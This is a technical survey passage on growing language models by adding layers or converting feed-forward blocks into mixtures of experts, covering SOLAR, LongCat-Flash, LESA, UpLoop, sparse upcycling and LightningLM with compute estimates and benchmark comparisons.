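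### Starting from zero or one layer

Bu goes to the opposite extreme, using parents with only one transformer layer or none. The parent with none is just an embedding table and an output matrix, so it predicts the next token from the current one alone. Bu trains one of these parents for most of the run, then expands it to full depth in one step. The new layers are either random or, if the parent has a layer, copies of it. These expansions don't preserve the function the parent computes, and the loss jumps.

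Such a late expansion works because of the learning-rate schedule. Under the warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises over the first 2% of the run, stays constant for most of it, and falls to zero at the end. 12-layer models expanded during the constant phase took about 16 billion tokens to match the loss of a model trained at full size from the start, whether they were expanded early or late. Under the common cosine schedule, in which the rate declines gradually after warmup, models expanded halfway through or later failed to catch up.

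Bu calls the catching-up period the mixing time. A developer can measure it with little compute by expanding a trial run right after warmup. The real expansion should then happen at least that long before the final decay. In the longest runs, this put the expansion at step 480,000 of 600,000, or 80% of the way through.

The largest target was a 60-layer model with 7 billion parameters, grown from a zero-layer parent with 0.15 billion. Its compute, relative to full-size training on the same tokens, was

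(0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 7) / 7 ≈ 0.22

This saves nearly 80%, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the full-size model's. The saving depends on the parent being much smaller than the target. For a 124-million-parameter target, the zero-layer parent has 39 million parameters, nearly all of them in the embedding table, so the same calculation gives a saving of about 55%.

To test whether the small model contributed anything, Bu trained a full-size model from scratch for just the 120,000 steps that made up the last fifth of the run. Its loss was clearly worse, so the small model's training did carry over. Only about 8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute came before the expansion, so a count that started there would miss far less than in cases where a developer grows a heavily trained parent.

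The 7-billion-parameter run was short for its size. If it ran for the same 600,000 steps, it trained on about 39 billion tokens at the batch size Bu gives, or fewer than six per parameter. Smaller models in the study trained on 50 or 100 tokens per parameter and still showed large savings, but the study does not test a large model at the training lengths now common.

Bu also tried three ways of handling the optimizer state: keeping it for the old weights, copying it to the new layers as well, and discarding all of it. All three led to similar final losses, though copying was less stable.

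### Exact preservation and final quality

Cao and colleagues write that preserving the function makes learning steadier and improves performance. The steadier learning is easy to see because the loss does not jump, but there is much less evidence that the final model is better.

Karp, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape-Aware Growing*, grew a trained BERT model from 12 to 16 layers in 30 different ways and trained each version for 100,000 more steps. The loss immediately after growth had a correlation of −0.51 with the final loss, so versions that started better tended to finish worse. The loss after 5,000 steps had a correlation of 0.98 with the final loss. The version with the lowest initial loss finished at 1.788, compared with 1.746 for the best version. A model with 1.1 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

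However, none of the 30 versions preserved the function exactly. The closest had random layers on top, which had learned nothing and barely affected the output at first. The experiment shows that a low initial loss is not enough, but it did not test copied layers with zeroed output matrices, which keep their other trained weights.

Bu made that comparison directly and found that copied layers with a zeroed last matrix converged as fast as plain copies and avoided the jump in loss. The same paper warns elsewhere that zeroed matrices can slow learning, but the experiment is better evidence than that general argument. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) grew models from 400 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Adding zeroed layers gave a speed-up of 46.6% over training from scratch, and stacking, which disturbs the output, gave only slightly more, at 49.1%. They also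 tested a width expansion that preserved the function against a version with 20% random noise mixed into the new weights. After 40 billion tokens, the noisy version was slightly better.

Exact preservation doesn't seem to keep a model stuck near its parent's solution either. Liu and colleagues inserted one zeroed block at a time into image classifiers and trained them until they stopped improving. Their average test loss was 0.258, compared with 0.292 for identical networks trained from scratch, although the grown networks also benefited from their parents' training. On this evidence, an exact match matters most when little training remains after growth, because a model that starts with a jump in loss must use some of its remaining tokens to recover.

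## Copying trained layers: stacking and depth up-scaling

A developer can also leave the copied layers' output matrices unchanged, so that every copy is fully active from the first training step, but the grown model's output will then differ from its parent's. Several released models were grown this way, including one with 560 billion parameters.

### Two orders for the copies

Yang and colleagues sort the existing methods into two kinds, stacking and interpolation. To double a parent with three layers, stacking copies the whole group and puts the copy on top, giving the order 1-2-3-1-2-3. Interpolation puts each copy directly after its original, giving 1-1-2-2-3-3. LLaMA Pro uses a form of interpolation that copies only some of the layers and sets the copies so that they initially have no effect on the model's output.

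A parent with two layers and a running vector of one number shows why active copies change the output. Layer A adds 1 to whatever it receives. Layer B adds the number it receives, which doubles it. Starting from 3, the three models compute

parent, A-B: 3 → 4 → 8

stacked, A-B-A-B: 3 → 4 → 8 → 9 → 18

interpolated, A-A-B-B: 3 → 4 → 5 → 10 → 20

Each layer adds to the running vector, so an active copy adds to it again. This changes the output unless the copies' additions happen to cancel out, and nothing in the parent's training makes that likely.

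In the stacked model, nearly every layer still receives its input from the layer that preceded it in the parent. The exception is the second copy of layer 1, which receives the output of layer 3 but was trained to take embeddings directly. Interpolation avoids this jump, but half of its layers receive their input from a copy of themselves.

Some developers choose an order between stacking and interpolation. *JAI-1* (2025), a report on a Thai-language model, describes dividing the parent into blocks of B consecutive layers and repeating selected blocks in place to produce a model with 64 layers. At each repetition, the last layer of a block feeds the first layer of the same block, a step back of B − 1 layers. Blocks of one layer give interpolation, and one block containing the whole model gives stacking. The report notes that repeating many blocks disrupts the original order in more places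 than a single seam does, and the developers added scaling factors to keep the flow of information close to the parent's.

Copied layers start to diverge at the first training step without added noise, because each copy sits at a different depth and receives different input vectors and gradients. They therefore avoid the symmetry problem of duplicate neurons.

### SOLAR and depth up-scaling

The best-known model grown by copying layers is SOLAR 10.7B, from the South Korean company Upstage. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) call their method depth up-scaling in *SOLAR 10.7B*. They started from a 32-layer transformer with the published weights of Mistral 7B. Because its parent is known, SOLAR is useful for testing methods that try to identify a model's parent from its weights.

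The procedure takes two copies of the parent. It removes the last 8 layers from the first copy, leaving layers 1 to 24, and the first 8 from the second, leaving layers 9 to 32. It then puts the second group on top of the first, making 48 layers. Layers 9 to 24 now occur twice, while layers 1 to 8 and 25 to 32 occur once. Where the groups join, layer 9 receives the output of layer 24, whereas in the parent it received the output of layer 8.

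For a parent with n layers and m layers cut from each copy, the grown model has

s = 2(n − m)

layers, and layer n − m feeds layer m + 1. Kim and colleagues chose s first. They wanted a model between 7 and 13 billion parameters that would fit their hardware, and s = 48 then required m = 8.

The stated reason for trimming the copies is to reduce the jump at the seam between them. Stacking two full copies would connect layer 32 to layer 1, a difference of 31 in the layers' original positions. With 8 layers cut from each copy, the difference is 15. Cutting more would reduce it further but leave fewer layers. With 16 layers cut from each, layer 16 feeds layer 17 and the result is the parent model again.

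Kim and colleagues believe that the smaller jump let the model recover quickly, but they did not test this. They did not train a version with complete copies or try other values of m, because continued pretraining took too much time and money. They list these missing comparisons among the paper's limitations.

The model performed worse than Mistral 7B immediately after the growth step. Kim and colleagues report that it recovered rapidly during continued pretraining, but they don't publish a loss curve. They also don't disclose how many tokens or which data they used for this stage, though they list the datasets and sample counts for the later fine-tuning. The training compute after growth is therefore unknown. By the formula 6PD, every 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining would have added about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

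After continued pretraining, SOLAR averaged 66.04 on six standard tests, compared with 60.97 for Mistral 7B, 65.86 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 67.87 for Llama 2 70B. A fine-tuned version averaged 74.20, higher than every other model in the paper's table, including some several times larger. These scores date from late 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced all those in the comparison.

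SOLAR scored higher than its parent on all six tests, but the gains were very uneven. Its school mathematics score rose from 37.83 to 55.50, which accounted for 58% of the gain in the average, while its general knowledge score rose only from 64.16 to 65.48. The added layers, mathematical text in the continued pretraining, or both could explain this pattern. Continuing to train Mistral 7B on the same data without adding layers would have separated these explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

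### How fast a grown model recovers

Yang and colleagues later measured the damage SOLAR's procedure does before any further training. Growing Llama 3 8B to 48 layers raised its perplexity from 5.20 to 7.81. For Llama 3 70B, perplexity rose from 1.98 to 4.21. The same procedure, adapted to the depth of Qwen2.5-32B, broke the model completely, raising its perplexity from 3.78 to infinity.

Cao and colleagues provide the control that the SOLAR paper lacks. They trained all the weights of the original 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and of a 48-layer version made by SOLAR's procedure, using the same 1.5 billion tokens of educational web text for both. The grown model averaged 64.24 on seven tests and the original 66.25. In a similar comparison using Qwen3 8B, the grown model scored 72.36 and the original 73.59. So 1.5 billion tokens were not enough for the grown models to catch up with originals trained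 on the same data. Upstage may well have trained SOLAR for much longer, in which case the two papers' results are compatible.

In a narrow specialty, growing a model can help after less training. In *XMainframe*, Dau, Dao and colleagues (2024) adapted the coding model DeepSeek-Coder 7B to mainframe computers and COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. They took two copies of the 30-layer model, cut the last 6 layers from one and the first 6 from the other, and joined them so that layer 24 of the first copy feeds layer 7 of the second. The grown model has 2(30 − 6) = 48 layers and 10.5 billion parameters. They trained both the original and the grown model on specialist text, then on specialist questions and answers.

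On multiple-choice questions about mainframes, the grown model got 77.89% right and the 7-billion-parameter version got 68.57%. On open questions they scored almost the same, 20.93 and 20.43, on a measure of overlap with a reference answer. On summaries of COBOL code, the grown model scored 62.58 on the same measure and the smaller one 22.23. Dau and colleagues used language models to generate most of the questions and answers, and they drew the test items from the same collection as the training items. Much of the grown model's advantage on summaries may therefore come from fitting the style of that collection more closely.

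The specialist text came to only 236 million tokens. One pass over it with 10.5 billion parameters takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same as pretraining the 7-billion-parameter parent on about 350 million tokens. Even including the general text and fine-tuning that Dau and colleagues added, nearly all the computation used to train this model must have taken place before it was expanded to 48 layers.

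The choice of layers to copy also affects how much performance the grown model has to recover. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes growing an 8-billion-parameter model to 48 layers. The developers used cosine similarity to measure how much the running vector changes from layer to layer, and used the results to choose layers 7 to 29 as the source of their copies. The grown model scored close to its parent on benchmarks before any further training. Like SOLAR, it has only one copy of each of the first and last few layers.

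### LongCat-Flash

Meituan grew its own model near the start of a single long training run, whereas SOLAR's developers grew a finished model that another company had published. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan first trained a 14-layer mixture-of-experts model from random weights on tens of billions of tokens. It then stacked two copies to make 28 layers, without removing any, so that layer 14 of the first copy fed layer 1 of the second. The rest of the architecture stayed the same. The finished model has 560 billion parameters, of which an average of about 27 billion are active per token, and its main pretraining covered about 20 trillion tokens.

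Meituan carried over the training state along with the weights, including the sample counters and the learning-rate schedule. A sample counter tracks how far a run has got through its data, so the 28-layer model could continue with text that the 14-layer model had not seen. The learning rate also continued from where it was, with no second warmup. The training log therefore shows growth as a change in the model's shape partway through one run, whereas SOLAR came from two runs by two companies.

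The growth step saved very little computation. A model with half the layers has roughly half the active parameters, say 13.5 billion. Even if "tens of billions" means 90 billion tokens, the small model's training took about

6 × (13.5 × 10⁹) × (90 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

and the full run took about 3.2 × 10²⁴. The small model therefore accounts for some 0.2% of the total at most, and training at full depth from the start would have added only about as much again. Meituan's reason for growing the model was that it expected a better result from the same training.

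The published evidence for that expectation is a loss curve from a smaller mixture of experts with 6 billion active parameters. Its loss rose when the model grew, then fell faster than that of a model started from random weights, and ended lower. The report describes this as typical of many experiments. It offers no comparison at full size, which would have required a second run of 20 trillion tokens, so LongCat-Flash's own gain is unknown.

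Meituan suggests two explanations, both conjectures. Small models converge faster, so their weights may be a better starting point, and growing may act as a constraint that keeps the parameters from collapsing. Meituan also warns that training the small model for too long may make the large one learn less from each token, which would explain why it stacked so early. Stacking early also left the model almost the whole run to repair the seam between the copied layers, where none had been trimmed.

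### Building new layers instead of copying them

A copied layer does the same thing as the original, though the model may need something different at the new depth. LESA, a method from Yang and colleagues, instead treats the parent's layers as points along a path and uses a small neural network to try to predict a new layer between two neighbours.

LESA first takes one type of matrix, such as the one that produces the attention queries, from every layer and places all of them side by side. A singular value decomposition then expresses each layer's matrix as

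Wᵢ = UΣVᵢ

where UΣ is common to all layers and Vᵢ holds the coefficients specific to layer i. The small network learns to predict Vᵢ from Vᵢ₋₁ and Vᵢ₊₁. A 32-layer model supplies 30 training examples, from layers 1, 2 and 3 up to layers 30, 31 and 32. With prediction error as the only target, the predicted coefficients shrank towards zero, so Yang and colleagues added a term that rewards matching the size of the true ones. After training, the network receives two adjacent layers and outputs the coefficients for a new layer between them.

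LESA inserted 16 layers into the upper half of Llama 3 8B, producing a model with 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters. Before further training, its perplexity was 6.35, compared with 7.81 for SOLAR's procedure and 5.20 for the original Llama 3 8B. Models grown with LESA, LLaMA Pro and SOLAR's procedure were then trained on recent Wikipedia text for 6,000 steps, about 1.6 billion tokens. LESA averaged 64.30 on eleven tests, LLaMA Pro 62.67 and SOLAR's procedure 47.86. Training took 45.6 hours for LESA, 56.4 for LLaMA Pro and 75.6 for SOLAR.

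LESA's wide lead over SOLAR is weak evidence about the benefit of predicting layers, because training updated all the weights in the SOLAR model but only the new layers in LESA and LLaMA Pro. When Yang and colleagues unfroze the old layers in LESA, its loss also fluctuated and fell more slowly. LLaMA Pro is the better comparison, and LESA leads it by 1.6 points. Part of that lead may come from where the new layers are placed, since LESA puts them in the upper half of the model and LLaMA Pro spreads them throughout.

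Cao and colleagues start from a different flaw in simple ways of combining layers. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 5 in one layer may do the work of neuron 90 in the next. Averaging the two layers entry by entry would then blend unrelated neurons. Their method uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. If Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the weights of neuron i in the lower layer and neuron j in the upper one, the method looks for non-negative amounts Tᵢⱼ that minimise

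Σ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

on the condition that every neuron sends and receives its full share. It uses T to rearrange the lower layer to match the upper one and averages the two. Finally it sets the new layer's output matrices to zero, so that, unlike LESA, it preserves the function exactly.

The table shows each model's average score on seven tests after all the models trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens. Every grown model has 48 layers, and the scores are means over three random seeds.

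| Model | Weights trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not grown | all | 66.25 |
| SOLAR's procedure | all | 64.24 |
| LLaMA Pro | new layers | 68.52 |
| LESA | new layers | 68.75 |
| Optimal transport | new layers | 68.84 |
| Plain copies with zeroed outputs | new layers | 68.82 |
| Plain copies, active from the start | new layers | 68.59 |

Optimal transport ranks first, but plain copies with zeroed output matrices are only 0.02 points behind, less than the variation between seeds. The gap was 0.30 points in models of 1.72 billion parameters, so aligning the neurons seems to help slightly in small models and hardly at all in the larger one. The choice of which weights to train matters much more. All the models that froze their old layers beat the two that did not, one of which was the original Llama, probably because training all the weights on so little new text does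 more harm than good.

Zeroing the outputs of plain copies raised the larger model's average by 0.23 points and the smaller model's by 1.5, though both runs were short.

The placement of the new layers also affected the results. With optimal transport, the average score was 68.84 when they were in the upper half of the model, 68.28 in the middle and 68.39 in the lower half. Placing them in the upper half also cut training time from 14.9 hours to 12.9, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest layer being trained.

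When Cao and colleagues applied LESA to Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity jumped from 11.57 to 871.50, a weakness that LESA's original tests did not reveal. The model has 16 layers, which provide only 14 training examples. Building the 11.5-billion-parameter model with LESA also took them almost five hours, compared with 37 minutes for optimal transport. Yang and colleagues report a time of under five minutes, but that includes only training the small network, and Cao and colleagues suspect that the decomposition takes most of the time.

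Another approach is to copy less of each layer. Because copying a layer's feed-forward block adds many parameters and much computation, *MIDUS* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2025) replaces that block in the new layers with a memory from which each attention head retrieves stored values.

### UpLoop and the optimizer state

*UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) grows a model twice within one run and carries over more of the training state than the LongCat-Flash report specifies. It is designed to train a looped transformer, a model that sends the running vector through some of its layers more than once. Looping normally increases training compute without adding parameters. UpLoop offsets that increase with the compute it saves by starting with a shallow model.

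The models in the study end with 16 layers. Training begins with 4. Stacking two copies gives 8, and for the second growth step UpLoop keeps the first two and last two layers single and repeats the middle four three times:

2 + (3 × 4) + 2 = 16

In the last stage, four middle layers run twice for every token, so the vector passes through 20 layers in all.

The second growth step causes unusually little disruption where copied layers meet. If the original four layers are a, b, c and d, stacking gives the order a-b-c-d-a-b-c-d, and the second step repeats the middle four layers, c-d-a-b. Where one copy of this group follows another, a layer descended from b feeds one descended from c, as it did before the step. The 16-layer model is therefore a-b-c-d four times over, although the layers with the same letter have had time to diverge.

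Liang and colleagues copy each layer's Adam averages along with its weights, and both copies then train independently. The learning rate warms up once, then depends on the cumulative number of tokens, and doesn't restart when the model changes shape. They did not test any other treatment of the optimizer state, so their results don't show whether copying it helps. Bu found that copying the state made little difference to the final loss.

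They chose the length of each stage so that the total compute equals that of an ordinary 16-layer model trained on the same tokens. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters and 128 billion tokens, the four stages last 7,857, 10,863, 17,325 and 45,297 steps. The average depth over the 81,342 steps is

(7,857 × 4 + 10,863 × 8 + 17,325 × 16 + 45,297 × 20) / 81,342 = 16

At this size, UpLoop lowered the loss on unseen text from 2.433 to 2.398 and raised the average score on 22 tests from 22.99 to 27.52. Two-thirds of the rise comes from three tests in which the model reads a list of variable assignments and must give the value of one variable. On one of these, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 91.1%. Scores on the other 19 tests rose by about 1.7 points on average. All the training runs used a single random seed, but the loss fell by a similar amount at each of the three model sizes.

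Growth probably accounts for most of UpLoop's lower loss. In the smallest models, with 370 million parameters, the ordinary transformer reached a loss of 2.777 and UpLoop reached 2.743. A model that grew without looping, and was trained on 20% more text with the saved compute, reached 2.751, about three-quarters of UpLoop's improvement. A model that looped from the start reached only 2.759, despite using 20% more compute than UpLoop.

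At the end of training, layers copied from the same source in the second growth step were still more alike than other pairs of layers, with an average cosine similarity of 0.383 between their weights, compared with 0.024. Liang and colleagues also replaced one layer's attention or feed-forward computation with another's. When both layers descended from the same one of the original four, the loss rose by 0.029 for attention and 0.055 for feed-forward. When they did not, it rose by about 0.098 in both cases.

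With UpLoop, a model's parameter count also doesn't determine its computation in the usual way. The finished 1.3-billion-parameter model needs about 22% more operations per token than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, while its first stage needed far fewer. The formula 6PD, applied to the final parameter count and all the tokens, still gives the right total, but only because Liang and colleagues chose stage lengths that made UpLoop's total training compute equal to the ordinary model's. With any other division of the tokens, calculating the total would require the depth and length of every stage.

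## Turning one feed-forward block into many experts

Sparse upcycling grows a dense model by replacing some of its feed-forward blocks with mixtures of experts, without adding layers or increasing hidden width. Each expert starts as a copy of the block it replaces.

### The procedure

In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) started from a trained checkpoint of T5, a family of Google text models, and converted every second layer. In each of these layers, they copied the feed-forward block into 32 experts and added a router, a small matrix that turns a token's vector into a score for each expert. They set the router's initial weights to small random numbers, because the parent had no router, and copied everything else unchanged, including the attention blocks and the embeddings. They then resumed training with the parent's batch size and continued its learning-rate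 schedule from where it had stopped. The smallest model grew from 248 million parameters to 2 billion.

After extra training with 60% of the parent's compute, this model scored 79.2 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. With the same extra compute, the dense parent scored 77.1 and a mixture trained from random weights scored 74.5. That mixture needed about 120% of the parent's compute to catch up on the pretraining task.

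### When the first output matches the parent's

A mixture layer outputs a weighted sum of the experts that the router selects. If they are all copies of the parent's block F, and their routing weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, the output is

p₁F(x) + p₂F(x) + … = (p₁ + p₂ + …) F(x)

This equals F(x) only if the weights add up to one. Komatsuzaki and colleagues give the example of a token with three experts and weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for which the layer would output 60% of what the parent's block did. Dividing each weight by 0.6 gives 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 and restores the match. In one of their routing schemes, the experts choose the tokens. A token that no expert chooses gets no output from the layer, so the match still fails for that token.

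Whether the router's weights add up to one depends on whether it selects experts before or after applying softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. If a new router scores eight experts about equally and applies softmax first, each expert gets a weight of about 1/8, so the two selected experts together have only 1/4. If the router first selects two experts and applies softmax only to their scores, their weights add up to one. He, Khattar and colleagues (2024), in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, tried both orders at NVIDIA. Selecting first preserves the original model's function, but applying softmax first trained better, so they chose that and enlarged the experts' own weights to make up for the lost output. Komatsuzaki and colleagues likewise found that forcing the router's weights to add up to one lowered their language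 model's SuperGLUE score from 79.3 to 78.8.

An exact match delays part of the router's learning, which may help to explain these results. When the selected experts are identical and their weights add up to one, moving weight from one expert to another does not change the output, so the prediction error gives the router no gradient. Most developers add a second training objective that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, and the router does learn from that. But it can start learning which expert suits which token only once the experts begin to differ.

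The experts differ after the first training step because each one receives gradients only from the tokens the router sends it. How far they move apart depends on the learning rate. He et al. upcycled a model with 2 billion parameters at the low rate used at the end of its pretraining, and the experts stayed almost identical to the parent's block, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Raising the rate back to its pretraining peak lowered the similarity to between 0.6 and 0.7. The loss was higher at first than with the low rate, but ended lower.

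Evidence is mixed on whether to make the copies different from the start. Komatsuzaki et al. found that a little random noise had almost no effect and that a lot of it did harm. He et al. gained nothing by replacing half of each expert's weights with random ones. Other developers, including the Qwen1.5-MoE team, report clear benefits. *SPRI* (2026) notes that identical experts lack diversity, but that random changes can damage what the parent learned, especially when little training follows. As a compromise, it proposes deriving the differences between experts from a singular value decomposition of the parent's weights.

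### Splitting the block into smaller experts

Many recent mixtures use a large number of small experts. A developer can make these from a dense model by cutting its feed-forward block into slices. The block's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so the slices' outputs add up to the whole block's output.

He et al. cut a block into 8 slices and made 8 copies of each, giving 64 small experts. The router selects 8 experts for each token, and these reproduce the parent's block only if they include one copy of every slice. A random selection would do this for about one token in 260. In a trial without any safeguard, the loss started very high and never returned to the parent's level. They fixed this by giving all 8 slices the same set of router weights. If the third copy of one slice gets the highest score, the third copies of the other slices get the same score, so the top 8 experts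 form a complete block.

The output is still too small, because each of the 64 experts has a weight of about 1/64. He and colleagues corrected this by multiplying both of the expert's matrices by 4. Their model squares each neuron's value, so scaling the first matrix multiplies the output by 16 and scaling the second multiplies it by 4, for a total of 64. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists both techniques as features of NVIDIA's training library. *Marco-MoE* (2026) uses a different method to get an exact match. It first keeps all N slices active with equal weights of 1/N and multiplies the sum by N. It then adds more experts and randomly resets part of each one to make them differ, a technique called drop-upcycling.

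Qwen1.5-MoE, released by Alibaba's Qwen team in March 2024, is the best-known model built from slices. Its parent is the dense Qwen-1.8B. Each mixture layer has 64 experts. Four process every token, and the router selects 4 of the other 60. The model has 14.3 billion parameters and uses 2.7 billion per token. The team added some randomness to the starting weights and found that this sped up training considerably and improved the final model.

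The resulting model scored close to the dense Qwen1.5-7B on general knowledge (62.5 against 61.0) and school mathematics (61.5 against 62.5), but lower on multilingual tests (40.8 against 45.2). Qwen says it cost 75% less to train than the 7B model. Most of this saving probably comes from sparsity. Excluding embeddings, the model uses 2.0 billion parameters per token, compared with 6.4 billion in the 7B model, which cuts the computation per token by 69%. Training on a fifth fewer tokens would account for the rest. Qwen gives no token counts for either stage, so the model's cumulative training compute is unknown.

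An upcycled model can also be built from several trained models. *DivMoE* (2026) trains separate copies of a dense model on subjects such as mathematics, code and science, cuts the feed-forward blocks of each copy into slices, and combines all the slices in one mixture-of-experts model. The cumulative training compute of the combined model includes the compute used to train every copy.

### How long the head start lasts

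Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained dense models of up to 1 billion parameters for different lengths of time, upcycled them, and fitted a formula to the results. For mixtures with eight experts, two of them active, the loss is

L = 16.3 × D₁^(−0.043) × D₂^(−0.085 + 0.0008 ln D₁) + 8.53 × N₁^(−0.112) + 0.165

where D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the parent, D₂ the number used after upcycling, and N₁ the parent's parameter count without embeddings. More training of the parent lowers the loss through the factor D₁^(−0.043), but it also weakens the effect of D₂. For a parent trained on 10 billion tokens, the exponent of D₂ is −0.067. For one trained on 2 trillion, it is −0.062. The corresponding exponent for a mixture trained from scratch is −0.161, so that model starts far behind but improves much faster. Liew and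 colleagues suspect that the copies of a heavily trained block are already so well adjusted that they find it hard to specialize. They have no theory that predicts the interaction between D₁ and D₂.

The formula implies a break-even point of about 4 billion tokens for a parent with 1 billion parameters. Training the parent on 4 billion tokens, upcycling it and training on 4 billion more gives the same loss as training the mixture from scratch on 4 billion, so training the parent brought no benefit. The break-even point is even lower for larger models. Liew and colleagues also found that a developer without a trained parent gets better results by training from scratch, whatever the compute budget.

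The case is different when a heavily trained parent already exists, because the developer doesn't have to spend any more compute on training it. *OLMoE* (2024) upcycled a dense model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture of eight experts, trained it on another 610 billion tokens, and compared it with a mixture trained from scratch. The mixture trained from scratch caught up using less compute than the parent had taken, well short of the 120% in the T5 experiments, and the developers decided against upcycling. Liew and colleagues' formula also predicts that it would catch up with less training than the parent had, at roughly 900 billion tokens, less than half of the parent's 2 trillion. The developers also objected that an upcycled model has to keep some of its parent's design choices, such as how the weights were initialized.

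He and colleagues asked instead whether a company with a strong dense model should upcycle it or train it further. They took Nemotron-4 15B, which NVIDIA had trained on 8 trillion tokens, and used 1 trillion more for each option. Further dense training gave 65.3 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. An upcycled version with the same compute per token scored 66.2, a gain of 0.9 points, and the parent's training makes up eight-ninths of its cumulative training compute. Another upcycled version, with two full-size experts active, scored 67.6 but needed more compute.

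### Growing a mixture that has already converged

*Beyond Sunk Costs* starts from a parent that is already a mixture of experts. The team, led from Microsoft Research Asia, doubled the parent's layers and later its experts. They trained the parent on about 13 times the compute-optimal number of tokens, which they set at 20 per active parameter. The compute figures below use the formula 6PD, with P counting only active parameters.

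| Stage | Layers | Experts (active) | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 28 | 96 (6) | 18.0 billion | 2.2 billion | 600 billion | 7.8 × 10²¹ |
| Twice the layers | 56 | 96 (6) | 35.2 billion | 3.5 billion | 300 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| Twice the experts | 56 | 192 (12) | 69.1 billion | 5.6 billion | 100 billion | 3.4 × 10²¹ |

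The team added depth by interpolation because it beat stacking in their tests, though only once the parent had trained for longer than the compute-optimal amount. By that stage, the average size of the expert weights rose steadily from layer to layer. Stacking places a copy of the first layer, with its small weights, directly after the last layer, with its large ones. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the resulting drop in weight size was about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Meituan stacked LongCat-Flash well before its parent had trained that long, so its choice doesn't contradict this result.

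When the team doubled the number of experts, they also copied the router's weights and doubled the number of active experts, so the router selects both copies of every expert it would have chosen before. Because the two copies process the same tokens, they receive the same gradients and would stay identical, like the duplicate neurons in a widened layer. The team therefore added noise equal to 1% of the spread of the original weights. The noise left the loss about the same but raised test accuracy by about 1%. Using random weights for the new experts was much worse.

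The final model averaged 64.17 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, 6.18 points (10.6%) above a model trained from scratch with the same extra compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the parent. By the figures in the table, this was 45% of the total, so the model trained from scratch used only a little over half as much compute as the final model.

In a smaller experiment, the team saved 12 checkpoints while training the 3-billion-parameter model, doubled the depth of each and trained every grown model with another 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Accuracy was 38.8 with no parent, 42.1 with a parent trained for 8,000 steps, 47.0 at 40,000 steps and 49.0 at 88,000. Training the parent for longer helped, but with diminishing gains. The team then held the total compute fixed, so growing the model later left less compute for training it afterward. Most of these models did about as well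 as training from scratch or slightly better. Accuracy was 48.2 for growth at 32,000 steps and 46.1 for growth at 64,000. The team advises using at least the same order of magnitude of compute after growth as before it.

These findings agree with those of Liew and colleagues more than the paper's title suggests. A better-trained parent produces a better model if its training doesn't count against the developer's compute budget, but has little or no advantage if it does.

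### LightningLM and its failed steps

LightningLM, Shravan's model family of June 2026, grew through the following four stages.

| Stage | Layers | Routed experts (active) | Active parameters | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense seed | 8 | none | 1.78 billion | 1.78 billion |
| First mixture | 8 | 20 (2) | 2.24 billion | 4.96 billion |
| Deeper mixture | 20 | 20 (2) | 3.92 billion | 9.36 billion |
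| Final model | 20 | 460 (12) | 5.93 billion | 118.67 billion |

For the first mixture, Shravan kept a full copy of each dense block as an expert that processes every token. Each of the 20 routed experts received a random half of the block's neurons, so a given neuron has about a one-in-a-million chance, (1/2)²⁰, of being in none of them. Even so, the loss at the first step was between 5.0 and 5.8, compared with 2.9 for the dense seed, probably because the routed experts add their output to that of an already complete block. Shravan calls this conversion function-preserving, but it preserved the parent's knowledge better than its output.

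To reach 20 layers, Shravan used layers 1 to 8, then 1 to 4, then 1 to 8 again, so the model ends on the same layer as before and the output matrix still receives the kind of vector it was trained on. An alternative order that ended on layer 4 had a slightly lower loss in a short trial, 3.66 against 3.74. Shravan rejected it on principle and did not run the longer comparison that could have shown which order was better. For the last step, Shravan made 23 versions of each expert and reset a random half of the neurons in each.

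The most instructive of several failed attempts was hard to notice. The program that built the 460-expert model saved the weights under their names in the smaller model, but the larger model used different names for some of them. The loading software skipped the names that did not match, left those weights at their random starting values, and reported success. The file had the expected size, the parameter count was right because random parameters count too, and training ran normally. The only sign of the error was a first-step loss of about 2.95, compared with 2.55 after a correct load. A record of the intended growth step would have been wrong about this model, because some of its weights did not come from the smaller model. Shravan fixed the problem by going through the larger model's list of names, finding the source of each weight, and making loading fail if any was missing.

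In another failure, the experts' weights were intact but many experts went unused. When Shravan copied each expert 23 times, the router barely distinguished between the copies. It soon sent tokens to only one or a few in each group, so the rest received no training. The number of unused experts rose from 27 to 168 out of 460 within a few hundred steps. Choosing experts partly at random during this early period kept all of them in use. Both results come from notes on the training sessions, not saved logs, and from a trial model whose experts were closer copies than those in the released model. The released model's surviving logs show a milder form of the problem. They also show that it still used the ordinary selection rule, so partly random selection remains untested over a full training run.

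A third mistake affected an auxiliary part of the model that predicts a token further ahead. Its matrices have the same shape as an expert's, and the conversion program duplicated them too, adding useless parameters.

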